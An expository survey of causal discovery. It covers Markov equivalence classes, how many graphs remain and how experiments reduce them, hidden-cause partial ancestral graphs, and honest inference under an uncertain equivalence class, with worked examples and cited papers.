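Suppose someone wants to raise E and can raise A, B or C by one unit. Raising B adds 0.30 to E, which is more than raising A adds in either member of the equivalence class, so the data settle that B is better than A even though they leave the effect of A open. They don't settle whether A is better than C. Raising C adds 0.10, while raising A adds 0.15 if A causes B and nothing if B causes A. Choosing C over A therefore gives up at most 0.05, while choosing A over C could give up 0.10. A cautious person might prefer C for that reason.

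Some interventions can be compared without any numbers. If each variable has finitely many values, setting D to its best value gives an average result for E at least as good as any intervention on A, B and C. D is the only direct cause of E, so intervening on the other variables can only change how often D takes each value, and an average over those values can't be better than the best one. This holds in both members of the equivalence class. Park and Lee use the same argument to eliminate actions before running any experiment. When the graph is only partly known, their search keeps every set of variables that could be the best one to intervene on in at least one of the remaining graphs.

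*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) also treats every member of the class as a candidate. It is about recourse, or advice on how to change an unfavourable automated decision. Such advice can fail if it relies on an arrow that only some members contain.

A learner that can experiment may find the best action without discovering the graph. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) describes a system in which the only high-reward action sets certain variables to 1, which forces all the others to 1. A learner that keeps repeating this action gets as much reward as it can but never finds out which variables influence the reward.

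### Adding background knowledge

A single known fact can settle a claim that the data leave open. If A happened before B, B cannot have caused A, so the arrow must be A → B and the effect of A on E is 0.15. Such facts can also come from experts or earlier experiments.

One fact can also direct several lines, even when it concerns two variables with no edge between them. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation of Causal Background Knowledge*, consider the essential graph smoking — bronchitis — dyspnoea, which represents three directed graphs. If we know that smoking can cause dyspnoea, only smoking → bronchitis → dyspnoea remains.

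When the known facts are direct causes, Meek's rules are enough to incorporate them, as in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026). Perković's criterion also works for the resulting graph, except that a path no longer counts as possibly causal if an arrow runs from a later variable on it to an earlier one, even if the two are not neighbours on the path. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) similarly extends the tests for definite and possible causes.

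Some knowledge cannot be drawn as arrows. For example, knowing that X causes Y may tell us only that X directly causes at least one of two other variables. Fang and colleagues found that such facts never make an effect identifiable if the implied arrows don't already do so, though they can shorten the list of values the effect might have.

Background knowledge can be wrong, and the data can reveal the error only if it contradicts every member of the class. The belief that E causes D, for example, contradicts both members of the five-variable class. But an analyst who wrongly believes that B causes A will find that the data fit perfectly, and will conclude that A has no effect on E.

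### What "never" means

If the members disagree about a claim, more records of the same variables under the same conditions will never settle it. Increasing the number of records from a hundred to a million turns a rough estimate of the correlation between A and E into one very close to 0.15, but both members predict that value. The list of possible effects becomes more precise, yet it still contains both 0.15 and 0.

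An experiment that sets A would reveal the direction of its edge with B, as in the coin example. Sometimes measuring another variable is enough, without any intervention. Suppose A causes B, and the analyst starts recording a second cause of B that is not adjacent to A. The two causes then form a v-structure at B, which fixes the arrow A → B.

A further assumption about the form of the mechanisms can also settle the direction, as in the earlier example with coin-flip noise. Weaker assumptions can leave more claims open. If the analyst doubts the assumptions used to find the class, there may be several candidate classes, and a claim is settled only if it is true in every member of every candidate class or false in all of them. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for identifying an effect in this case. If there may be hidden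 common causes, the analyst has to use a partial ancestral graph, which has its own criterion for identifying effects.

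## How many graphs remain, and how experiments reduce the number

Two graphs fit the independences in the five-variable example. Equivalence classes range in size from one graph to more than anyone could list.

### From one member to n!

The largest classes consist of complete graphs, in which every pair of variables is adjacent. Such a class has one member for each possible causal order, so n variables give n! members, which is 6 for three variables and 3,628,800 for ten. The collider X → Y ← Z is alone in its class. A row of n variables joined by plain lines has n members, as Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) show in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*. Each member has one starting variable with every arrow leading away from it, because two starting variables would make arrows collide somewhere between them.

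Most Markov equivalence classes are small. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counts the classes of DAGs on up to ten variables. For ten variables there are more than 10¹⁸ classes, with 3.73 members on average. About 27.5 per cent of these classes have one member, and 99 per cent have at most 24.

This average gives every class the same weight. Someone studying a particular system needs the size of the class that contains the true graph, and a randomly chosen graph is more likely to come from a large class than a small one. For example, the 25 DAGs on three variables form 11 classes, with an average of 2.3 members. But if we pick one of the 25 DAGs at random, its class has 3.2 members on average, because six of the 25 are complete graphs, which all belong to the same class.

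Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that, if every DAG is equally likely, this second average also stays bounded as the number of variables grows. The averages of the squared size, the cubed size and every higher power also stay bounded, so very large classes are extremely rare. The share of DAGs that are alone in their class tends to a positive constant, estimated from simulations at about one in 14.

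### Why sparse graphs are different

If every DAG is equally likely, most of the probability falls on dense graphs. In a typical DAG on 100 variables, about half of all pairs are adjacent, so each variable has around fifty neighbours. Two adjacent variables rarely have all their other parents in common, so few arrows are covered. Many variables also have parents that are not adjacent to each other, which creates v-structures. Complete graphs are denser and have no v-structures, but they make up a negligible share of all DAGs.

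Researchers usually expect real causal systems to be sparse, with only a few direct causes for each variable. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved that sparse random DAGs typically belong to equivalence classes whose size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

Their proof counts covered arrows, which are arrows that can be reversed on their own without leaving the class. Suppose a DAG has k covered arrows and no two of them share an endpoint. Reversing one changes only the parents of its own endpoints, so the rest stay covered. Each of the k arrows can therefore point either way independently, and the class has at least 2ᵏ members. For example, if twenty variables form ten separate cause-and-effect pairs, the class contains 1,024 graphs.

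The arrows must all be covered in the same DAG. Having k plain lines in the essential graph that share no endpoint isn't enough. For example, a row of six variables contains three such lines, but its class has six members, not eight. In each member, the only covered arrows are those that leave the starting variable, and these share an endpoint.

Sparse DAGs have many covered arrows near the start of the causal order. If X has no parents and is the only parent of Y, then X → Y is covered. A large sparse DAG has many variables with no parents and many with exactly one, while a typical dense DAG has few of either.

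To make this precise, Jahn and colleagues include each possible arrow with probability p and discard any graph that contains a directed loop. Setting p to one half makes every DAG equally likely. They study values of p that are at least 6/n but shrink faster than 1/log n as the number of variables n grows. With probability tending to one, the number of members is then at least

$$2^{\,c\,\frac{1/p}{\log^2(1/p)}}$$

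for some positive constant c. If the average number of neighbours stays fixed as the system grows, p is proportional to 1/n, and the exponent grows like n/log² n.

This result describes very large systems. The constant in the proof is so small that, for a million variables and p = 6/n, the lower bound on the number of separate covered arrows is less than one. Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of smaller graphs, since the theorem gives little idea of how large a typical class is for twenty or fifty variables.

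Hidden common causes and feedback each produce large classes even when the graphs are not sparse. Jahn and colleagues prove that for uniformly random graphs on n variables, the average class has at least 2^(cn²) members, for some constant c > 0, if the graphs allow hidden common causes. If the graphs allow feedback but no hidden causes, the average class has at least 2^(n/12) members.

Hidden causes have this effect because they can make an arrow optional. Suppose X → Y → Z, and a hidden variable causes Y and Z. Adding the arrow X → Z changes none of the independences, because X and Z are already dependent. If Y is not held fixed, they are dependent through the chain. If Y is held fixed, they are dependent because Y is a collider between X and the hidden variable. The data therefore do not determine even the skeleton. The count would be lower if optional edges were always drawn, as they are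 in the maximal ancestral graphs that a PAG summarises.

With feedback, the direction of a loop is often ambiguous. Jahn and colleagues show that reversing any loop of three or more variables does not change the independences if one also moves each arrow entering the loop back by one variable. A graph with k such loops that share no variables therefore has at least 2ᵏ equivalent graphs.

For DAGs, we can find the size of a class without listing its members. The size is the product of the numbers of ways to direct each separate group of lines. Squires and Uhler describe an algorithm that computes it in polynomial time, while earlier methods could take exponential time. The same algorithm can draw members at random, which lets a researcher estimate how much a proposed experiment would reveal on average.

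### What an experiment adds

In the simplest kind of experiment, a researcher chooses some variables, called the target, and sets each of them at random, independently of everything else. This erases the arrows into the target. What the experiment reveals about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two the researcher sets:

| Variables set | What the experiment reveals about the pair |
|---|---|
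| Neither | whether they are adjacent |
| One | whether that variable is a direct cause of the other |
| Both | nothing |

Two DAGs are interventionally Markov equivalent for a given list of experiments if they can produce the same distributions in all of them. Observational data count as an experiment with an empty target. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that this holds exactly when the two DAGs are Markov equivalent in the ordinary sense and, for every experiment, have the same skeleton after one erases the arrows into the target. The theorem requires each variable to be untargeted in at least one experiment, which observational data guarantee.

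The interventional essential graph summarises the members of the class that remain after the experiments, just as the ordinary essential graph summarises the whole class. Every edge with exactly one end in an intervention target becomes an arrow, and Meek's rules may then turn more lines into arrows.

In the five-variable example, A — B → D ← C with D → E, randomising A settles the direction of the line between A and B, which was all that remained open. A and B remain dependent if A causes B and become independent if B causes A, so either result leaves a single DAG. Randomising B would work equally well, and the researcher could then calculate the effect of A on E from the observational data without setting A. Randomising only C, D or E would leave the line between A and B undirected.

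The observational data still matter. If a researcher has only the experiment on A and finds that A and B are independent, B may cause A or there may be no edge between them.

A single experiment can also direct edges far from its target. Suppose seven variables stand in a row joined by plain lines, and a researcher randomises the fourth. If the fourth variable affects both neighbours, it is the starting variable and every arrow leads away from it. If the third affects the fourth instead, the starting variable is one of the first three, and rule 1 directs all the lines to the right of the fourth. That leaves three members of the class, and randomising the second variable distinguishes between them. The same method works on the other side, so two experiments are always enough to find the true graph among the seven members.

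*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that if each experiment has at most R distinguishable outcomes, t experiments can distinguish at most Rᵗ possibilities, even if the researcher uses earlier results to choose each experiment. In the row of seven, randomising one variable has at most three outcomes, so any strategy that randomises one variable at a time needs at least two experiments in the worst case.

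### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider a researcher who starts with no knowledge of the graph. They assume causal sufficiency, no feedback and perfect knowledge of the independences in each experiment. If the researcher can set only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for more than two variables, and in the worst case no strategy needs fewer. If there is no limit on how many variables the researcher can set at once, the number falls to log₂ N, rounded down, plus one. With a limit of k variables per experiment, where k is less than half of N, it is

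$$\left(\frac{N}{k}-1\right)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

For 16 variables, these formulas give:

| Most variables set at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 |
| No limit | 5 |

We can derive the 5 by numbering the variables from 0 to 15 in binary, with four digits each. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second sets every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the four experiments sets exactly one of them. The fifth experiment is a round of observation, which shows which pairs are adjacent. By the same formula, a thousand variables need only ten experiments, though each may involve setting hundreds of variables independently.

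A researcher who already has the essential graph needs fewer experiments. Eberhardt (2012) conjectured in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* that the number depends only on the size of the largest clique, the largest set of variables in which every pair is joined by a plain line. If this clique has c variables, log₂ c experiments, rounded up, are enough and in the worst case necessary. Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) proved the conjecture in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*.

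Their method gives each variable a colour so that no line joins two variables of the same colour. In an essential graph, c colours are always enough, because every loop of four or more lines has a shortcut. The researcher then numbers the colours in binary and chooses targets by the digits, as before. Cliques set the limit because an experiment can at best split them in half. If three variables are all joined to each other, at least two are either both set or both left alone, so one experiment may not direct all three lines.

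The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to resolve. A row of twelve variables has a class of twelve graphs, and one experiment that sets every second variable always resolves it, because each line then joins a variable that was set to one that was not. Eberhardt discusses another class of twelve graphs, on only five variables. V, W and X are all joined to one another, as are W, X and Y, and Y is also joined to Z. The largest clique has three variables, so this class can require two experiments. Randomising X alone is enough if the true graph is one of two members of the class, but randomising Z alone is never enough.

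These are worst-case figures, and typical graphs can be much easier to identify. In *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019), Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues studied random DAGs in which each pair of variables is adjacent with a fixed probability. As the number of variables grows, the expected number of single-variable experiments needed to find the whole graph approaches a constant. But because the probability is fixed, these graphs are dense, like those behind Schmid and Sly's result.

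*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) compares dense and sparse graphs when each experiment targets one variable chosen at random. In dense graphs, the expected share of arrows that researchers get wrong falls in inverse proportion to the number of variables. For sparse graphs, the proven upper limit on this share does not shrink as the graph grows.

The counts also leave out sampling error. According to *FOCUS* (2026), much of the research on choosing experiments in advance assumes a known essential graph and error-free results from each intervention. Hauser and Bühlmann dropped these assumptions in simulations of linear Gaussian systems. With 50 records per target, random single-variable experiments did as well as carefully chosen ones, but with 5,000 records the careful choices did noticeably better. With little data, then, a researcher may gain more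 from extra records than from a better choice of target.

Hidden common causes and feedback require additional experiments. If X causes Y, the two are dependent whether or not a hidden variable also affects both, so an independence test on the pair can't reveal the hidden variable. A researcher can instead compare P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)), which will usually differ if there is a hidden common cause. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) combines such comparisons with independence tests for systems that may have both hidden common causes and feedback. The method finds every arrow, and every hidden common cause except those of two variables that also cause each other. For the arrows, and for hidden common causes of non-adjacent variables, the number of experiments is within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible worst-case number.

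If the system is linear with non-Gaussian noise and has feedback but no hidden causes, the number of experiments needed depends on its loops. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) takes as a lower bound the size of the smallest set of variables whose removal would break every loop. In simulations without estimation error, a strategy that chose each target after seeing the previous result came close to this bound.

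### Imprecise interventions and unknown targets

Researchers often can't fully control a variable. For example, a drug may reduce a gene's activity while the gene's usual causes continue to affect it. Squires and Uhler call this a soft intervention, as opposed to a hard one, which cuts the variable off from its causes.

Soft interventions can direct the same edges as hard ones if there are observational data for comparison. Suppose a researcher raises A by one unit on average without cutting it off from its causes. The average of B rises by 0.50 if A causes B, and does not change if B causes A. A and B remain correlated in both cases, so the researcher needs the observational data to tell them apart. After a hard intervention, the experimental records alone would be enough, because A and B would be independent if B caused A. If the soft intervention shifts A by only a tenth as much, the researcher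 needs roughly a hundred times as many records to detect the change in B.

An intervention may also affect more than its intended target, as can happen with a drug or a change to a network's activations. Suppose B causes A, and a researcher who means to raise only A also raises B. If the researcher assumes that the intervention acted only on A, the rise in B will look like evidence that A causes B.

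Treating the intervention as an extra variable, T, can avoid this mistake. T equals 1 in the experimental records and 0 in the observational ones. It has no causes in the system, and it has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism the intervention changed. Squires and Uhler describe an algorithm that uses this idea to learn the targets together with the graph. If T and B are dependent but become independent given A, the intervention changed only A, and rule 1 gives T → A → B. If T and B are independent but become dependent given A, T → A ← B is a v-structure, so B causes A. If no set separates T from either variable, as in the accidental case, the intervention changed both mechanisms and the line between A and B stays undirected.

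## How the limit depends on what is assumed

In the five-variable example, the essential graph determines the effect of B on E without an experiment. But the causal hierarchy theorem, which people also cite in arguments about what language models can learn, states that observational data never determine all the effects of interventions. The two results are consistent because they are based on different assumptions about which models are possible.

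### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues state the theorem for structural causal models. In such a model, unmeasured background variables have a joint probability distribution, and each measured variable has a function that computes its value from background variables and other measured variables. Several functions may use the same background variable, so the theorem covers systems with hidden common causes. It assumes finitely many measured variables, each with finitely many values, and no feedback.

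A fully specified model answers every question about seeing, doing and imagining. Doing collapses to seeing, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with it on all questions about seeing also agrees with it on all questions about doing. Imagining collapses to doing if the same holds one level up. By the theorem, the models with any such collapse form a set of measure zero. The measure is ordinary volume in a space where each point stands for all the models that give the same answers to every question. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of a collapse.

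The exceptions behind the word "almost" occur only between doing and imagining. For example, if a fair coin sets X and Y copies X, the results of all possible experiments determine every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every model, some other model produces the same records but gives different answers about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also makes this point.

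The proof builds that other model in one of two ways. If some measured variable affects another in the true model, the alternative has a single hidden variable that sets all the measured ones, none of which affects any other. If no measured variable affects another, the alternative adds an effect that doesn't show in the data. Suppose that in the true model one fair coin decides whether a patient is treated and another decides whether the patient recovers. In the alternative, patients are treated when the two coins match, and they recover if the first coin is 1. Treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is 0 and second is 1, but they are never treated because their coins differ. Treatment and recovery are independent in both models. If everybody were treated, however, half the patients would recover in the true model and three quarters in the alternative.

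Both constructions use a hidden common cause, so causal sufficiency rules them out. Under this assumption, a DAG and a distribution with no zero probabilities determine the result of every intervention. But any distribution factorises along any ordering of its variables, so with five variables the analyst would still have 120 orderings to consider. Faithfulness reduces the candidates to a single Markov equivalence class, which has two members in the five-variable example.

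The theorem therefore does not limit what an analyst can learn after making these assumptions. Models without hidden common causes have measure zero among the models it covers, because independent disturbances require exact equalities between probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and give faithfulness as an example of a mild assumption that often lets analysts recover parts of the graph.

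### Restricting the form of the mechanisms

With stronger assumptions, an analyst can distinguish between members of the same class, as in the earlier example with coin-flip noise. The same method works for continuous variables. Let X and N be independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N. An analyst who assumes a linear relation with independent noise can fit a line in each direction and look at the residual, the difference between a variable's actual value and the value the line predicts.

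If we predict Y from X, the residual is N, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 whatever the value of X. If we predict X from Y, the best line is X = Y/2, and the range of the residual, M = (X − N)/2, depends on Y:

$$|M|\le 1-\tfrac12|Y|.$$

The residual is independent of the supposed cause only if that cause is X, so the analyst concludes that X causes Y.

Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that two sums of this kind, each containing both X and N, can be independent only if X and N are both normal. The method therefore works if either the cause or the noise is not normal. But if both are close to normal, the dependence between M and Y is slight and takes many records to detect.

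If the relation is curved and the noise is additive, the causal direction can be identified even when the noise is normal. Suppose X is normal with mean 0, and Y = X² + N, where N is independent normal noise with a small variance. An additive-noise model in the other direction would need X to scatter around some curve in the same way at every value of Y. But when Y is near 4, X is near either 2 or −2, and when Y is near 0, X is near 0. So the model fits in only one direction here, although in special cases, including the linear Gaussian one, it fits in both.

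Another approach keeps the linear Gaussian model but assumes that all noise terms have the same variance. If X has variance 1 and Y = X + N, where N also has variance 1, then the reverse model is X = Y/2 + M. In that model the cause, Y, has variance 2 and the noise, M, has variance ½, so the assumption excludes it. With two variables, the cause always has the smaller variance.

This conclusion depends on the units of measurement. If we record Y′ = Y/2 instead, Y′ has variance ½ and X = Y′ + M, where M also has variance ½. The assumption now favours Y′ as the cause of X, though nothing in the system has changed. For two variables, we can always choose units that satisfy the assumption in either direction. The assumption is therefore useful only if we have a reason to expect equal noise in the units used.

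Data can refute these assumptions. If the residual depends on the supposed cause in both directions, no linear model with independent noise fits the pair. But a good fit in one direction does not confirm the assumption. In the example with evenly spread variables, exactly the same records would arise if Y caused X through

$$X=\tfrac12Y+\left(1-\tfrac12|Y|\right)U,$$

where U is independent of Y and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The noise in this mechanism shrinks as Y moves away from zero, so it is not additive. Only the analyst's belief that noise is additive excludes it. Experiments on a few pairs from the same field would be better evidence for that belief than any number of further observations.

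When there are hidden common causes, the method may still find the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose X = H + G and Y = ½X + H + K, where H is a hidden common cause and the disturbances G, H and K are independent and non-normal. Substituting for X gives Y = ½G + 1½H + K. The data would be the same if G were the hidden common cause and H were X's own disturbance, with Y = 1½X − G + K. The effect of X on Y could therefore be either ½ or 1½. The direction is still settled, provided there is no feedback. If Y caused X, some disturbance would have to affect only X, but G and H affect both variables and K affects only Y.

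*Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) works out which graphs remain indistinguishable in this setting when hidden variables and feedback can be arranged in any way. Dai and colleagues start from the fact that non-Gaussian data reveal how strongly each disturbance affects each measured variable, except for the order and scale of the disturbances. Earlier methods usually restrict the hidden variables, for example by requiring each to have enough measured effects of its own. Dai and colleagues describe such restrictions as often too strong and impossible to test.

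### A different choice of variables

So far the analyst has received a list of variables and looked for arrows between them. The same records can also be described with other variables, some of which may be computed from those on the list.

When some variables are functions of others, there is generally no DAG that is both Markov and faithful to their distribution. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example of the following kind. A gas's temperature is a function of the energies of its particles. Suppose a thermometer shows the temperature plus some noise. The reading is independent of the energies given the temperature, and independent of the temperature given the energies, because the energies fix the temperature. In a DAG, those two separations would imply that the reading is unconditionally separated from both the temperature and the energies,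 but the reading depends on both.

An alternative comes from Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. It begins with a finite set of possible states of the world. A factorisation of this set is a collection of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. Three definitions follow:

- The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
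- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is *strictly before* Y if the history of X is contained in that of Y and is smaller.

Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Conditional orthogonality corresponds to conditional independence in the same way, so it plays the role that d-separation plays in causal graphs.

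The simplest application has two bits, X and Y. Let V be "X xor Y", which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. We can add probabilities to Garrabrant's example by supposing that X and V are independent and that each is 1 a quarter of the time:

| X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9/16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/16 |

X and Y are dependent, so their essential graph is X — Y, which leaves the direction open. But if we treat the independence of X and V as orthogonality, their histories share no factors. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V. None is in V's, so X's whole history lies within Y's. By the same argument with X and V exchanged, V's history also lies within Y's. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's.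 X is therefore strictly before Y.

This does not contradict the theorem on Markov equivalence. The same table would arise if Y caused X, and X were 1 in half of the cases where Y is 1 and in a tenth of the cases where Y is 0. In that model, X and V are independent only because of those exact numbers. Garrabrant's method excludes such coincidences, so it extends faithfulness to variables that the analyst computes from the measured ones.

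Some failures are detectable, as with ordinary faithfulness. If X and Y are fair and independent coins, all three pairs among X, Y and V are independent. If every pair were also orthogonal, X's history would lie inside Y's, but the two histories would share no factor. This is possible only if X is constant.

Instead of a DAG, the method assumes that independent background factors determine everything measured. This assumption is weak on its own because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, every distribution has a trivial single-factor model in which all non-constant variables have the same history. The method infers the time order by treating the observed independences as structural.

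"Before" is also a weaker relation than "causes". Suppose a hidden bit sets X and also affects Y directly. X can then be strictly before Y, even though setting X by hand would not change Y.

Garrabrant suggests that the order may also show which concepts are more basic. For example, a symbol might be either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with its number independent of its colour. If "bleen" is defined as "blue and 0, or green and 1", then number and colour both come strictly before bleen, just as X and V come before Y. The paper leaves open whether any procedure can always decide if a given time order follows from a given list of independences.

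### Allowing for hidden causes

Without causal sufficiency, the partial ancestral graph (PAG) replaces the essential graph. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) define it in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* by the marks at the ends of its edges. Each mark is an arrowhead or a tail if all the equivalent graphs agree on it, and a circle if they differ.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps through other variables |
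| X ↔ Y | neither causes the other, and hidden causes explain their association |
| X ∘→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may or may not cause Y |
| X ∘—∘ Y | either may cause the other, or neither may |

Some patterns of independence, such as the four-variable one that makes Verma and Pearl's 1992 algorithm stop, require a hidden cause. *Markov Equivalence for Ancestral Graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) gives a medical example of this with two randomised AIDS treatments. One causes an infection as a side effect, and the other affects CD4 count, a measure of how far the disease has progressed. The patient's underlying health, which nobody records, affects both outcomes. An ancestral graph, the kind of graph that a PAG summarises, represents this hidden cause with a two-headed arrow between the outcomes.

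The test for equivalence also changes, because two ancestral graphs can have the same skeleton and v-structures without being equivalent. Suppose P → Q ← R and Q → S, with an edge between R and S, and no edge between P and either R or S. Among DAGs, Meek's second rule gives R → S. With hidden causes, R ↔ S is also possible if the edge between Q and R is two-headed. The two cases imply different independences. With the two-headed edges, Q alone separates P from S, but with R → S, the separating set must also contain R.

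In the five-variable example, dropping causal sufficiency turns the essential graph into the PAG

$$A \circ\!\!-\!\!\circ\, B \,\circ\!\!\rightarrow D \leftarrow\!\!\circ\, C,\qquad D \rightarrow E.$$

Ali, Richardson and colleagues (2005) prove in *Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* that every arrowhead in the essential graph remains when hidden variables are allowed, as long as some DAG fits the independences. We still know that D causes neither B nor C, but we no longer know that B and C cause D, since hidden variables could explain both associations.

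| Effect on E of | With causal sufficiency | With possible hidden causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 or 0 | not settled |
| B | 0.30 | not settled, not even in sign |
| C | 0.10 | not settled |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The effect of D on E remains identifiable when hidden common causes are allowed, because B and E are independent given D. If a hidden variable caused both D and E, D would be a collider between that variable and B, and conditioning on D would make B and E dependent. Jaber and colleagues call an edge *visible* if the independences rule out a hidden common cause in this way.

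Their algorithm uses visible edges to calculate effects. It works through the variables step by step, and can calculate the effect of intervening on one if no chain of possible hidden common causes links it to any variable it might directly affect. Adjustment compares cases with equal values of some chosen set of variables and then averages the results. The algorithm can calculate from a PAG every effect that adjustment can, and some for which no suitable set exists.

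With only two variables, a PAG settles almost nothing, and the earlier clinic example from Park and Lee, where only the oldest fifth of patients get treatment A, shows why this caution is right. If the age threshold for recovery under B is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the recovery rates are:

| Treatment | Among patients who received it | If everybody received it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 |

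Park and Lee show that the ranking reverses whenever the threshold for B is between 0 and 0.4. Under the DAG "treatment → recovery", the left-hand column shows the effects of treatment. The PAG has a circle at each end of the edge, so it does not identify any effect.

The records do limit the possible answers. If everybody received B, recoveries among the four fifths who already get it would equal 20 per cent of all patients, and the remaining fifth could add between 0 and 20 per cent. The recovery rate under B therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.4. By the same reasoning, the rate under A lies between 0 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which treatment is better. Recording age would reveal the hidden cause, but the analyst would still have no records of younger patients on A.

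A PAG is built only from independences, but hidden-variable models can also restrict the data in other ways. Suppose Z affects X, X affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both X and Y. This graph implies no independences among the three measured variables, but it can't produce data in which X is always 0 while Y copies Z, because Z can affect Y only by changing X.

Such restrictions become more important as the number of variables grows. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) groups graphs by the full set of distributions they can produce, assuming the causal order of the measured variables is known. Independences alone single out ten of the 15 groups for three measured variables, but fewer than a tenth of the groups for four. A PAG may therefore leave more graphs open than the data do.

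### When the class itself is uncertain

With a finite sample, an analyst doesn't know the independences exactly, so even the equivalence class is uncertain. Under faithfulness and causal sufficiency, a good method will find the right class for any fixed system if the sample is large enough. But no sample size is large enough for every system, because the dependences that distinguish two classes can be arbitrarily weak.

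How much this matters depends on which edge is weak. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, considers a linear Gaussian system in which X and Z both cause Y, W causes X, and X and Z are adjacent. Z is a common cause of X and Y if Z → X, but transmits part of X's effect on Y if X → Z. The two graphs belong to different Markov equivalence classes because only the first has the v-structure W → X ← Z.

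Suppose every variable except Y has variance 1, and Y = 0.4X + 0.6Z plus noise. If Z causes X, the total effect of X on Y is 0.4. If X causes Z, the total effect is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the coefficient on X → Z. The correlation between W and Z also differs between the two graphs. It is zero if Z causes X, and otherwise it is the product of the coefficients on W → X and X → Z.

| W → X | Edge between X and Z | Correlation of W and Z if X → Z | Effect of X on Y if Z → X | Effect if X → Z |
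|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.412 |

In the last two rows, the analyst must distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, which takes tens of thousands of records. If the edge between X and Z is weak, a mistake about it hardly changes the estimated effect, and Zhao calls the edge benign. If W → X is weak, a mistake changes the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 or from 0.7 to 0.4, and Zhao calls the edge malignant.

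An honest 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true effect at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever of the allowed models is true. Near a malignant edge that is too weak to detect, it must stretch from about 0.4 to 0.7, however large the sample is. An analyst who knew the graph could report an interval whose length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio of the first interval's length to the second's grows at least as fast as √n. Near a benign edge, this ratio stays bounded.

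Zhao's main test for a malignant edge is to remove it from the true graph and check whether the effect is still identifiable. Without W → X, the line between X and Z has no direction, so the effect isn't identifiable. An edge that passes this test can still cause the same problem if another equivalence class also fits the data and the effect isn't identifiable in that class. Honesty has no downside for 8,186 of the 8,426 combinations of a five-variable graph and a benign edge. These results apply to large samples from linear Gaussian systems in which a single edge is weak.

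Much of the extra length comes from requiring a single interval. An analyst can instead report one short interval around 0.4 and another around 0.7. Zhao proves that the union of the intervals from all candidate graphs is an honest confidence set, and that its total length exceeds the ideal by at most a bounded factor, provided the analyst knows which pairs of variables might be adjacent. This union is IDA's list of possible effects with an allowance for sampling error and uncertainty about the equivalence class.

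In *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models*, Edgar and Battey (2026) report a set of graphs instead of a set of effects. For Gaussian data, they test each candidate graph against a model with no missing edges and keep every graph that the test does not reject at the chosen level. Members of the same Markov equivalence class fit equally well, so they keep either all members of a class or none. With a small sample, the set may contain several classes.

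The hardest wrong graphs to reject are those with the right skeleton. Suppose the truth is the chain X → Y → Z, with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of neighbours. The correlation between X and Z is then 0.01, whereas under the collider X → Y ← Z it would be zero. A graph with a different skeleton gets some correlation wrong by about 0.1, which is ten times as much, so rejecting the collider takes about a hundred times as many records as rejecting such a graph. With a thousand records, the analyst would usually find the right skeleton but would keep both the collider and the chain, leaving the direction of the edge between Y and Z open.

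## Does a language model's training data count as observational?

The limits described so far apply when nobody has set the variables being recorded. Whether they apply to a language model depends on what its training text contains. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents, many of which describe experiments.

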